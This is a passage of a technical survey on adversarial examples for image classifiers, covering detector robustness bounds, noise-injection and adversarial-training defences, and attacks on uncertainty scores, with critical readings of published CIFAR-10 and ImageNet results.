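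Conversely, a classifier that is robust within $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust within $\epsilon$. The detector rejects $\hat x$ if any input within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. For the detector to accept a wrongly labeled $\hat x$ at distance $\epsilon$ from $x$, the point halfway between them would need the same wrong label. But that point is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is always right. The detector also rejects clean inputs on which the classifier isn't robust. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 45.8% robust accuracy against PGD at a budget of 8. If PGD found every weakness, the network would give a detector with 45.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 16, but the detector would also answer correctly on only 45.8% of clean images.

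Both constructions are impractical, because searching a whole ball of inputs to a neural network is computationally intractable. Tramèr argues that they still bear on practical detectors, because they need no additional training data, and data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and the difficulty is carrying this over to new ones. Nobody knew how to use extra computation at prediction time to make a classifier more robust. A robust detector would therefore be as surprising as a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half the perturbation size.

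He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only detection rates, he added up the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error, and subtracted the total from 100%. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier much more robust than the best in existence. One CIFAR-10 detector had an implied robust accuracy of 75% at an $L_2$ budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that budget. The gap was much smaller for Feinman and colleagues' detector, at 43% against 36%.

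Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, so their high detection rates are no evidence of security against an informed attacker. Their developers might say that they never promised such security. The theory fits better with figures that come with a proof. The best certified classifier kept 39% accuracy at a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, and the best certified detector kept 37% at a budget of 8.

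Tramèr assumes for simplicity that detectors are deterministic, but notes that the proofs extend to randomized ones. He leaves open whether randomness at prediction time can make a model more robust, which is the question that matters for weight noise.

### What defenders can reply

An imperfect detector can still be worth having because it makes attacks harder. Evading detection took five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10, and the attacker also has to average over many random draws, which takes more computation. How much this helps the defender depends on what limits the attacker. The extra distortion doesn't help a human reviewer, who still couldn't see the change, but it would push some attacks over a distortion limit fixed in advance.

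Some recent detectors held up better in their developers' own adaptive tests. *AdROD* (2026) describes a system for self-driving cars that generates an ensemble of object detectors and uses their disagreement to decide what to trust. The attacker places a patch in the scene to hide an object. Adding a term to the attacker's objective to make the ensemble members agree didn't help the attack, apparently because hiding the object conflicts with keeping the members in agreement. The simple targeted attack on a classifier has no such conflict, so object detection may be a more favourable case for the defender. Tramèr's proof also doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of their size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

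The attack on AdROD became weaker when the attacker used more ensemble members, even though more draws normally make an attack stronger, as Däubener and Fischer explain. The optimisation may have worked poorly, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt.

In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector that learns to recognise adversarial inputs from a network's hidden layers, without using any measure of uncertainty. Against attacks aimed at the classifier and detector together, it had an average AUROC of 0.877 and labelled 70.8% of inputs correctly at a fixed threshold. If half of those inputs were adversarial, its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to about 58%. With the classifier's 15% error on clean images, Tramèr's formula gives a robust accuracy of at least 27% at a budget of 8. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison reached 79% at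 a budget of 4, so a claim of 27% is quite believable but modest. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for stronger adaptive attacks.

Many real attackers know nothing about the detector, as with the phishing pages that NIST describes. Against them, detection rates on standard attacks are the relevant figures, and some are high. *USAD* flagged 96.1% of batches altered by BIM at a budget of 3 and all of them at 6, though only 19.6% at a budget of 1. But detectors based on entropy can fail even against unaware attackers. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD brought them close to the worst possible score without using any knowledge of the detector, so an attacker could evade them by accident. Dropout variance did better against C&W, but C&W stops near the boundary by default, so a defender who relies on attackers being unaware of the detector also relies on them stopping early.

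A more accurate posterior might still make detection work against such an attacker. The results for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo give this some support, since it came closest to the true posterior and its uncertainty was the hardest to manipulate. But its average prediction was no more robust, with an accuracy of 0.57% under PGD on MNIST, where the theorem on vanishing gradients would suggest high accuracy. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is limited to small networks, and the one tested had only about 100,000 weights, so nobody knows whether the advantage grows or disappears with size. Among the methods that do scale, function-space inference was no better than ordinary variational inference on CIFAR-10 under PGD+, at 20.09 against 19.89.

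Other researchers no longer expect the posterior to provide robustness on its own. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) starts with variational networks and adds explicit defences, such as training on attacked inputs with added Gaussian noise. PGD+ is one of its tests.

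## The case for training with noise and adversarial examples together

Averaging over random weights does not make a network robust by itself, and adversarial training makes it only partly robust, since the trained network still mislabels about half of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Several research groups have tried combining the two by adding random noise to a network while training it on adversarial inputs. They expect the noise to smooth the network, so that its output changes less when the input changes slightly. If the noise stays on at test time, repeated runs also give a disagreement score without further training.

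The argument contains three separate claims:

1. Fewer attacks succeed.
2. The attacks that do succeed leave the network uncertain, so a detector can catch them.
3. The detector still catches them when the attacker knows about it.

Most of the experiments test only whether fewer attacks succeed. Yuan and colleagues say that research on weight noise has mainly aimed at accuracy or robustness, without connecting the noise to uncertainty estimates. Their noise method does estimate uncertainty, but it doesn't involve adversarial training.

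### How noise changes the training loss

The linear model from the earlier sections shows what training with noise does. Let $m$ be the margin of a training input, counted as positive when the label is correct. A common loss for two labels is $L(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where the correct label has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. Weight noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|x\|$. To second order, the average loss over the noise is

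$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\|x\|^2\, p(1-p)$$

The added term penalizes training inputs for being near the decision boundary. With $\sigma\|x\| = 1$, the penalty is about 0.12 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.009 at a margin of 4. Training can lower it by moving the boundary away from the training inputs, which is the smoothing that supporters want. But if the noise level is trainable, training can also lower the penalty by shrinking $\sigma$, which is usually easier.

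### Parametric Noise Injection

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection* (PNI), let training choose the noise level. Each weight $w$ in layer $l$ becomes

$$\tilde w = w + \alpha_l\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_l^2)$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the spread of that layer's weights and $\alpha_l$ is one trainable number for the whole layer. An $\alpha_l$ of 0.1 means that the noise is a tenth as spread out as the weights. All the coefficients start at 0.25. The training loss gives equal weight to clean images and to images altered by PGD, with fresh noise in every run of the network.

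He and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

| Training | Noise coefficients at the end | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.001 to 0.009 in every layer | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with the noise off during the attack | 5.856 in one layer, at most 0.006 in the rest | 71.0% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial, with the noise on during the attack | 0.049 to 0.771 in the first five layers, at most 0.033 in the rest | 84.9% | 45.9% |

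Without adversarial training, the noise fell almost to zero, as expected from the formula. Adversarial training probably preserves some noise because an attack computed with one noise draw works less well on the next, so noise lowers the loss on the adversarial half of the training data. This would also explain why the method failed when the noise was turned off during the attack.

If this explanation is right, the noise persists through training because it weakens the training attack, so the weights learn from easier adversarial inputs. One of He and colleagues' results fits this. Plain adversarial training reached 39.1% accuracy under PGD. The same network trained with PNI reached 45.9% with its noise on, but only about 31.5% when they switched the noise off at test time. Some of the shortfall from 39.1% may come from the half of the training loss computed on clean inputs. In the deepest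 network they tried, however, PNI with the noise off reached 41.6%, compared with 40.1% for plain adversarial training.

He and colleagues argue that the gain comes from smoother weights rather than from confusing the attacker. They point out that the advantage held against attacks of up to 100 steps, and that attacks transferred from another network did less damage than direct ones. But their attacks used one noise draw per step instead of averaging over several. They also measured how far the C&W attack has to move an image, with mixed results. The average distance was 2.62 with PNI and 2.39 without it for one network, and 1.95 with PNI and 1.97 without it for another.

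Most layers ended up with almost no noise, which matters for a detector because the noisy copies then differ mainly in their first few layers. The loss also rewards the copies for agreeing on the correct label of every adversarial image in the training set, not for disagreeing on images they get wrong.

### Adv-BNN

A Bayesian network has a more principled way to stop the noise from shrinking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, give each weight a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and train this distribution $q$ on adversarial inputs:

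$$\max_{q}\; \sum_i \; \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\ln p(y_i \mid x_i', w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)$$

The inner part is the attack, as in ordinary adversarial training, but it must now lower the average log-probability of the correct label over the weight draws. The KL term keeps the spreads from shrinking to zero. Liu and colleagues found this term too strong for small datasets and large networks, so they multiply it by a factor between 0 and 1.

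They also explain why the combination might work. To first order, adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget minimises

$$L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

so it penalises a loss that rises steeply around the training images. On CIFAR-10 the loss stays steep around *test* images, and Liu and colleagues hoped that random weights would flatten it there too. They concede that both methods control the same steepness, so it isn't obvious that using both should help.

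In their experiments, it helped a lot. The table shows accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, with budgets converted to the 0–255 scale.

| Budget | 0 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 17.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 68.7% | 45.4% | 26.9% | 18.6% |

The same Bayesian network without adversarial training gave no defence. It was also very similar to an undefended network, because adversarial images made on either one did about 85% as much damage to the other as a direct attack did. Random weights seem to help only when combined with adversarial training.

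Adv-BNN averages over 10 to 20 weight draws for each prediction, so Liu and colleagues could have computed a disagreement score from the same draws. They didn't, and their results measure only how many attacks succeed.

### Forcing the noise to stay large

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, noticed that PNI's coefficients keep falling during training. They add noise to the outputs of layers instead of to the weights, and alternate between training the weights with the noise levels fixed and training the noise levels. When training the noise levels, they set a minimum level and reward larger noise, with the reward fading over time. On ResNet-20 this gave 51.1% accuracy under PGD, with slightly lower clean accuracy than PNI.

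In their C&W tests, the attack had no fixed budget, so it always beat plain adversarial training. When the attack stopped as soon as it crossed the decision boundary, Learn2Perturb still classified 83.6% of the images correctly, and PNI 66.9%. When the attack had to give the wrong label a logit lead of 5, those figures fell to 34.8% and 0.8%. The noise mostly corrects the labels of images that have only just crossed the boundary, the same images that label-change detectors catch.

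Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, put random weights with a trainable mean and spread into one layer near the input, and set a minimum for the spread. Accuracy under PGD was 69.5% with the minimum. Without it, most of the spreads fell close to zero and accuracy was 54.6%, barely above the baseline's 52.2%. They chose the minimum so that two draws of the weights would often give dissimilar gradients, which would make an attack computed on one draw work poorly against the next.

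### Weak attacks and weak baselines

The obvious objection is that such a defence only defeats attackers who don't average over the randomness. There is a warning sign of this in Ma and colleagues' results. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, should do more damage than PGD, and PGD should do more than single-step FGSM.

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.7% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
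| Random weights | 66.5% | 69.5% | 73.6% |

Against the baseline, the longer attack is stronger than the one-step attack, as expected, but against the network with random weights it is weaker. This reversal is a known symptom of gradient masking. As Ma and colleagues describe their test, the attacker draws one set of random weights and attacks the network with those weights fixed, but the network then draws new weights for its prediction. Their main experiments don't include an attack that averages over many draws, so the 69.5% is weak evidence of how the network would perform against one.

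Zimmermann ran an averaged attack on Adv-BNN on STL-10, and its advantage over a well-tuned ordinary network disappeared. He then retrained Adv-BNN with averaged attacks. Under the averaged attack, the retrained network's accuracy was 31.2% at the smaller budget and 13.4% at the larger one, only 0.6 and 2.6 points above the ordinary network. He thought such a small lead could come from the choice of training settings. Problems in the published code kept him from evaluating CIFAR-10, so he did not directly test the gains in the table above.

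Jeddi and colleagues later ran an attack on CIFAR-10 that averages over 80 draws per step. PNI kept 48.7% accuracy, Adv-BNN 51.2% and Learn2Perturb 53.3%. All three beat the 46.1% they list for plain adversarial training. This suggests that some of the benefit is real.

But 46.1% is a low baseline. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, got 49.1% from plain adversarial training by stopping when robustness on held-out images peaked. They also used a harder test, the worst of six 100-step attacks, whereas Jeddi and colleagues used a standard seven-step PGD attack. The comparison across papers is rough, but against this higher baseline PNI's lead disappears and the other two methods' leads become uncertain. Zimmermann's ordinary network also caught up partly through better tuning.

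A randomised network keeps some protection even against an averaged attack. Däubener and Fischer also found that the number of draws the defender averages hardly affects accuracy under attack. One dropout network had 42.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a single draw and 42.8% with a hundred. If this carries over to adversarially trained networks, which they did not test in those experiments, a defender could use many draws to measure how much they disagree without making the network easier to attack.

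Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* that many earlier noise defences fail against powerful attacks. Their method randomly shifts the mean and spread of each feature channel. They report that adding it at test time raises the accuracy of many defeated models to between 50% and 80% under the C&W attack. Noise can restore the correct classification of images that have only just crossed the decision boundary, so it would be useful to know how these figures change when C&W is set to a higher confidence.

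### The worst weight change instead of a random one

Adversarial weight perturbation gets its smoothing without any random noise. Training looks for a small change $v$ to the weights, as well as a change $\delta$ to each image, that together raise the loss as much as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta + v,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

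The training program first turns the images into adversarial examples, then moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, and computes the training update there. The aim is to find a network whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly, because such networks tend to do better on new images.

Most random weight changes barely affect the score, as the linear example showed. With $n$ weights, the worst change moves the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as a typical random change of the same length, or a thousand times for a million weights. Random noise therefore has to be much larger to have a comparable effect.

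After training, the network has one fixed set of weights. Its measured robustness is easier to trust because an attacker has nothing to average over. But a detector can't compare random draws of the weights, so it has to rely on something else, such as the network's confidence. Addepalli and colleagues described the method as the state of the art in 2021, although in their own tests its robust accuracy was only slightly higher than that of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (49.8% against 49.1%) and slightly lower on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes (25.2% against 25.4%).

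### Rejecting images on which the draws disagree

Addepalli and colleagues come closest to testing all three claims together. They combine adversarial training, random noise and a rule for rejecting uncertain inputs, but they add the noise to the features rather than the weights. For each image, a ResNet-18 produces 512 means and 512 spreads, the system draws a random feature vector from them, and a final layer classifies that vector.

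Training alternates between adversarial and clean images. For the adversarial step, the program attacks the images with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8 and then applies one step of adversarial weight perturbation. Besides the usual loss, it penalises three things:

- features that stray from a standard bell curve
- a difference between the feature distributions of an image and its attacked copy
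- a change in the prediction for the attacked image when the noise is switched on

The last penalty helped, even though it trains the draws to agree on attacked images and the detector relies on disagreement. When Addepalli and colleagues removed it, the share of test images for which some attack got a wrong answer accepted rose from 33.7% to 38.7%. They don't explain why the penalty helps.

At test time, the system draws 100 feature vectors and takes the most common label. This adds only about 2% to the computation, because only the last part of the network runs again. On CIFAR-10, the system rejects the image if fewer than 33 of the 100 draws give that label. This rule is lenient, since a wrong label needs only 33 draws to pass. Addepalli and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejects at most 10% of the clean images it would have classified correctly, and they set the thresholds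 for every other method the same way.

Accuracy on accepted inputs has to be defined carefully, because one attack on an image may fail where another succeeds. Let $C$ be the share of images that the system accepts and labels correctly under every attack, and $W$ the share for which at least one attack gets a wrong answer accepted. The measure is

$$\frac{C}{C + W}$$

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results under six attacks of 100 steps each. Several of the attacks directly target the gap in score between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. The last column shows the share of images that were rejected under at least one attack.

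| Training and score | Clean accuracy on accepted images | $C/(C+W)$ | $W$ | Rejected under some attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, confidence | 91.9% | 51.2% | 42.0% | 44.2% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, confidence | 89.1% | 53.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| Feature noise, confidence | 89.1% | 54.1% | 35.8% | 42.2% |
| Feature noise, vote of 100 draws | 89.6% | 56.2% | 33.7% | 47.4% |

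Most of the improvement comes from the rejection rule. Before any rejection, the noisy network had 51.0% robust accuracy, only 1.2 points more than adversarial weight perturbation. With the rule, the share of images on which some attack got a wrong answer from the noisy network fell from 49.0% to 33.7%, a reduction of about 31%. The reduction was 22% for adversarial weight perturbation and 18% for plain adversarial training, both with confidence as the score. On CIFAR-100 the gap is wider, with a reduction of 31% for the noisy network and 11% for plain adversarial training.

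This supports the claim that successful attacks leave more uncertainty, but the noisy network also rejects more clean images. The 10% limit on rejections applies only to clean images it would have classified correctly. If every method reached that limit, the accuracies imply that voting rejected about 24% of all clean CIFAR-10 images, against 21% for adversarial weight perturbation. On CIFAR-100 it would have rejected about half, against 38% for plain adversarial training. Addepalli and colleagues warn that a self-driving car at high speed can't keep rejecting inputs.

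The noisy network's advantage also depended on the attacks. Against an earlier, weaker set of five attacks, its accuracy on accepted images was 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for adversarial weight perturbation. Against the stronger set, its lead shrank from nine points to about three.

To test the detector against attackers who know about it, Addepalli and colleagues designed new attacks and ran them on 1,000 images. One made the features of the attacked image resemble those of an image from another class. Another did something similar and also reduced the spread of the noise so that the draws would agree. Accuracy on accepted images stayed at about 70% under both, while the six standard attacks lowered it to 55.4% on the same images.

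The tailored attacks did worse, which is good news for the defence unless they were poor attacks. The one most like Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on dropout pushed all 100 draws towards the same wrong label, and it was among the weakest, leaving 84.3%. But it tried only one randomly chosen wrong label per image, whereas the attacks on the features tried an image from every class and counted the worst result.

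Averaging PGD over 100 draws raised accuracy on accepted images from 65.7% to 67.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.8% to 54.0% on CIFAR-100. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that single draws already give reliable gradients. If so, averaging should have changed very little, and the six-point rise on CIFAR-100 is hard to explain. PGD in this test aimed only for a wrong label and did not try to get the image accepted, so a two-stage attack like PGD+ would better test whether the detector can withstand an informed attacker.

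### Detection with and without the noise

One could test whether weight noise helps detection by training two networks on adversarial inputs in the same way, one with weight noise and one without, and comparing how well each flags the attacks that fool it. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

The last two rows of the table above come close for feature noise. They use the same trained network, apparently with the noise off in one case and on in the other. Turning the noise on and voting lowered $W$ from 35.8% to 33.7%. Addepalli and colleagues also doubled the noise for the vote, and the vote rejected more clean images, so the benefit of disagreement over plain confidence is small at best.

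Adding noise only at test time worked less well than using the network's confidence. In the same paper's supplement, Addepalli and colleagues took networks from plain adversarial training, added random noise to each image 100 times and took a vote among the resulting predictions. Under the weaker set of attacks, accuracy on accepted images was 51.6% with the vote and 59.4% with the network's confidence. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, the figures were 50.8% and 62.1%.

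Limited evidence suggests that training for more varied draws can help both robustness and detection. In *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification* (2020), Däubener and Fischer compared two ways of fitting a distribution over the weights, apparently without adversarial training. Against PGD on FashionMNIST, entropy had an AUROC of 0.348 after variational inference and 0.537 after their maximum-likelihood method, though the latter is still barely better than guessing. In their later work on sampling, the maximum-likelihood network's predictions varied more between draws, and the network was more robust, with 48.0% accuracy under attack compared with 36.5% for variational inference.

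The only result with actual weight noise, adversarial training and rejection together is for PNI, and it is poor. In Addepalli and colleagues' supplement, PNI had 34.7% accuracy on accepted images under the weaker attacks, compared with 59.4% for plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold. At least one attack got a wrong answer accepted on 47.7% of images with PNI and 30.1% with plain adversarial training. The comparison may be unfair, because the clean accuracy listed for PNI, 85.48%, matches what He and colleagues reported for the small ResNet-20 with its noise off, while the other network was a ResNet-18. Network size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because PNI was 25 points behind, and plain adversarial training lost only ten points of robust accuracy between ResNet-18 (49.1%) and ResNet-20 (39.1%).

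## Whether adversarial training improves or spoils the uncertainty score

Adversarial training changes a network's uncertainty score as well as its predicted labels. This could help a detector by making the score harder for an attacker to move, but it could also leave wrong answers with much the same score as right ones. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects the score without any separate defence. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that networks with higher robust accuracy are not reliably better at rejecting their own mistakes. Both can be true because a score that is hard to move may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

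### Attacks on the score itself

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv designed an attack that makes a network's confidence misleading without changing its answers. As Ledda and colleagues describe it, the attack lowers confidence when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong.

Suppose a network declines to answer when its confidence is below 0.75. It classifies one image correctly with a confidence of 0.90 and another incorrectly with a confidence of 0.60, so it answers only for the first. If the attack changes those confidences to 0.65 and 0.85, the network answers only for the second, which it gets wrong. Its accuracy before rejection is unchanged, so a developer who monitors only that figure would see nothing unusual.

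This attacker has to know the correct labels. Ledda and colleagues study two attacks that don't need them. An over-confidence attack looks for the allowed change that makes the uncertainty $U$ as low as possible, and an under-confidence attack looks for the one that makes it as high as possible:

$$\delta^{\downarrow} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} U(x+\delta), \qquad \delta^{\uparrow} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} U(x+\delta)$$

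An attacker can lower a model's uncertainty to get an input past a check that would have sent it to a person, or raise it to create needless work. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is unsure about a patient's data. An attacker could overload the hospital by making the model unsure more often.

They use entropy as the score and run both attacks with PGD. The over-confidence attack raises the probability of the label that the network already gives, and the under-confidence attack pushes all the probabilities towards being equal. The difference between the two resulting entropies is the uncertainty span:

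$$\text{span}(x) = H\big(f(x+\delta^{\uparrow})\big) - H\big(f(x+\delta^{\downarrow})\big)$$

Ledda and colleagues reason that every other attack on the score, including Galil and El-Yaniv's, must stay within this range, so one measurement covers them all. That is correct if the two searches find the true extremes. But the over-confidence attack searches only for changes that make the network more confident in its current label. It can miss other changes within the budget that would produce a confident wrong answer, the error a detector most needs to rule out.

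### Why robust networks are underconfident

Ledda and colleagues also have a theoretical argument, for two labels and unlimited data. Take an input whose label is A with probability $z$ and B otherwise, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that the network gives to A. Ordinary training minimises the average loss

$$-z\ln\alpha - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

which is lowest at $\alpha = z$. The network's confidence then matches the true probability.

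Now suppose that an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct label by $\beta$. When the label is A, the network trains on an image to which it gives A a probability of $\alpha - \beta$. When the label is B, it gives B a probability of $1 - \alpha - \beta$. The average loss becomes

$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

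With $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network's confidence on the clean input falls from 0.95 to 0.77, and its entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.54 nats. The formula can also be written as $\alpha = (1-\beta)z + \beta(1-z)$, which is the confidence an ordinary network would learn if each training label were flipped with probability $\beta$. Adversarial training therefore lowers the network's confidence to allow for a possible attack, even when the input is clean.

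Ledda and colleagues conclude from this that adversarial training should protect the score against both attacks that raise it and attacks that lower it. With two labels, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and an attacker can push fewer inputs to the boundary of a robust network. An over-confidence attack must also lower entropy by more, because it starts from a higher value.

The example suggests that this head start helps little by itself. With $\beta = 0.2$, the attacker can move the robust network's confidence anywhere from 0.57 to 0.97, so its entropy ranges from 0.68 down to 0.13, a span of 0.55. If the attacker could move an ordinary network's confidence of 0.95 by the same amount, its entropy would range from 0.56 down to 0, a span of 0.56. Underconfidence moves the range upwards but hardly narrows it. The range narrows when training reduces $\beta$, which can be close to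 1 for an undefended network, but the derivation takes $\beta$ as given.

The derivation also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that $\beta$ is the same for both labels and doesn't depend on $\alpha$. It only works for $\beta$ below 0.5, because the logarithms are undefined above that. Ledda and colleagues present the theory as a guide for research, not as a full account of real networks.

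### The spans of 23 robust classifiers

To test the theory, Ledda and colleagues took 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Fifteen classify CIFAR-10 images and eight classify ImageNet images. The researchers attacked 8,000 images from each dataset with 150 steps of PGD, at a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

As predicted, most of the networks were underconfident. On clean images, 21 of the 23 were right more often than their confidence implied, and the other two were overconfident by only one percentage point. (The formula Ledda and colleagues print for the gap between accuracy and confidence has the opposite sign, but their calibration curves support this reading.) In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 was right about 86% of the time with an average confidence of about 47%.

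After the over-confidence attack, 14 of the 23 networks were still not overconfident. The attack did the most damage to four of the ImageNet networks. The average confidence of one of them, which is correct about 56% of the time, rose from about 57% to about 84%.

The average span on CIFAR-10 was between 0.34 and 0.92 nats, out of a possible 2.30. On ImageNet it was between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. The CIFAR-10 range excludes one network with a span of 0.15, which Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable because its design is known to obscure the gradients that PGD needs.

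Robust accuracy predicts the span only loosely. Among the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between high robust accuracy and a narrow span is about 0.44. The ResNet-18 with an average confidence of 47% has the narrowest span but the third-lowest robust accuracy in the full list, and the network with the widest span is in the middle of that list.

Averages also hide differences between images. In four of the CIFAR-10 networks, the under-confidence attack left many images with an entropy near 0.1 but raised the entropy of others to about 1.6. An attacker who can choose which images to alter would pick the vulnerable ones.

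All 23 classifiers are robust models, so these results can't show how much adversarial training narrowed the span. The only comparison with an undefended network is in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. The average span was 2.64 for the undefended network and 0.25 for the robust one, out of a possible 3.04. Their different architectures may explain some of this tenfold gap, but its size is strong evidence that adversarial training helped narrow the span.

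### Whether robust networks reject their mistakes

A narrow span limits what an attacker can do to the score, but it doesn't ensure that wrong answers score higher than right ones, which selective classification needs. Sournac and colleagues measured whether they do for six existing kinds of adversarial training and for their own new method, EV-AT. They trained every network under the same conditions, with three runs for each of four augmentations (ways of randomly altering the training images). The main attack was AutoAttack at a budget of 8, and the uncertainty score for the existing methods was entropy.

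Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the network answers. Generalised risk is the share of *all* inputs that it answers wrongly. AUGRC is the average of this risk as coverage goes from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

It depends on both accuracy and ranking. Let $e$ be the share of wrong answers before any rejection, and let AUROC be the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a random right one. Then

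$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

The $e^2/2$ term remains even when the ranking is perfect, because full coverage includes the network's wrong answers. The rest comes from ranking mistakes. This AUROC measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, whereas most of the detector figures in earlier sections measured separation of adversarial inputs from clean ones.

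For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, the formula gives $0.117 + 0.006 = 0.123$ under AutoAttack and $0.011 + 0.017 = 0.028$ on clean images. AUGRC therefore mostly reflects accuracy when about half of the answers are wrong, and ranking when few are. A method can improve its AUGRC under attack by making fewer mistakes, even if its uncertainty score gets worse at identifying the remaining ones.

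IKL-AT, one of the six methods, trains a network to make similar predictions on clean and attacked images, and adds adversarial weight perturbation. Its accuracy, averaged over the four augmentations and over clean and attacked images, was 69.90%, compared with 68.05% for plain adversarial training. Its AUGRC was slightly worse, at 8.00 compared with 7.85 (multiplied by 100, as in the rest of this section). Sournac and colleagues use this as an example of robustness improving while uncertainty estimates get worse.

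Splitting the average into attacked and clean images shows that IKL-AT had the better AUGRC on attacked images with all four augmentations, averaging 11.83 against 12.53. It did worse only on clean images, averaging 4.16 against 3.17. The table shows the results for all six methods with basic augmentation. TRADES-EMFF combines TRADES with a model of uncertainty.

| Training | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUROC, PGD (100 steps) |
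|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.6% | 2.79 | 12.32 | 0.868 | 0.975 | 0.777 |
| Plain, with weight perturbation | 53.6% | 2.96 | 11.64 | 0.851 | 0.966 | 0.765 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 3.83 | 12.82 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.777 |
| TRADES, with weight perturbation | 55.9% | 3.58 | 11.26 | 0.810 | 0.939 | 0.782 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 3.48 | 11.27 | 0.814 | 0.932 | 0.777 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 3.67 | 14.03 | 0.801 | 0.932 | 0.766 |

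Sournac and colleagues write that IKL-AT and TRADES with weight perturbation have the best robust accuracy here but a comparatively weak AUGRC under attack. In their own results, however, these methods' AUGRCs of 11.27 and 11.26 are the lowest of the six, and lower is better. The AUROC results partly support their claim. Under AutoAttack, both methods' uncertainty scores separate wrong answers from correct ones less well than those of plain adversarial training. The AUGRC doesn't show this because it also improves with accuracy, and both methods are more accurate.

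Even that difference depends on the attack. Under 100 steps of PGD, all six methods have an AUROC between 0.765 and 0.782. This is probably because the standard AutoAttack program returns the original image when all its attacks fail. If Sournac and colleagues used it this way, the network's right answers in their test came from unaltered images and its wrong answers mostly from altered ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. PGD alters every image, so it also makes the network less certain of its right answers.

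Better evidence for their claim comes from a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. IKL-AT had higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training with every augmentation (49.3% to 50.9%, against 48.1% to 48.4%). But its AUGRC under AutoAttack was worse every time, because the extra mistakes in ranking outweighed the gain in accuracy. The difference was more than 1 point with three of the augmentations and a negligible 0.07 with basic augmentation.

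On CIFAR-100, by contrast, IKL-AT with the larger network had higher average accuracy and lower (better) average AUGRC than plain adversarial training with all four augmentations. With basic augmentation, for example, its accuracy was 47.9% against 44.1%, and its AUGRC was 17.5 against 19.3. Accuracy and AUGRC don't always improve together, so a developer has to measure both.

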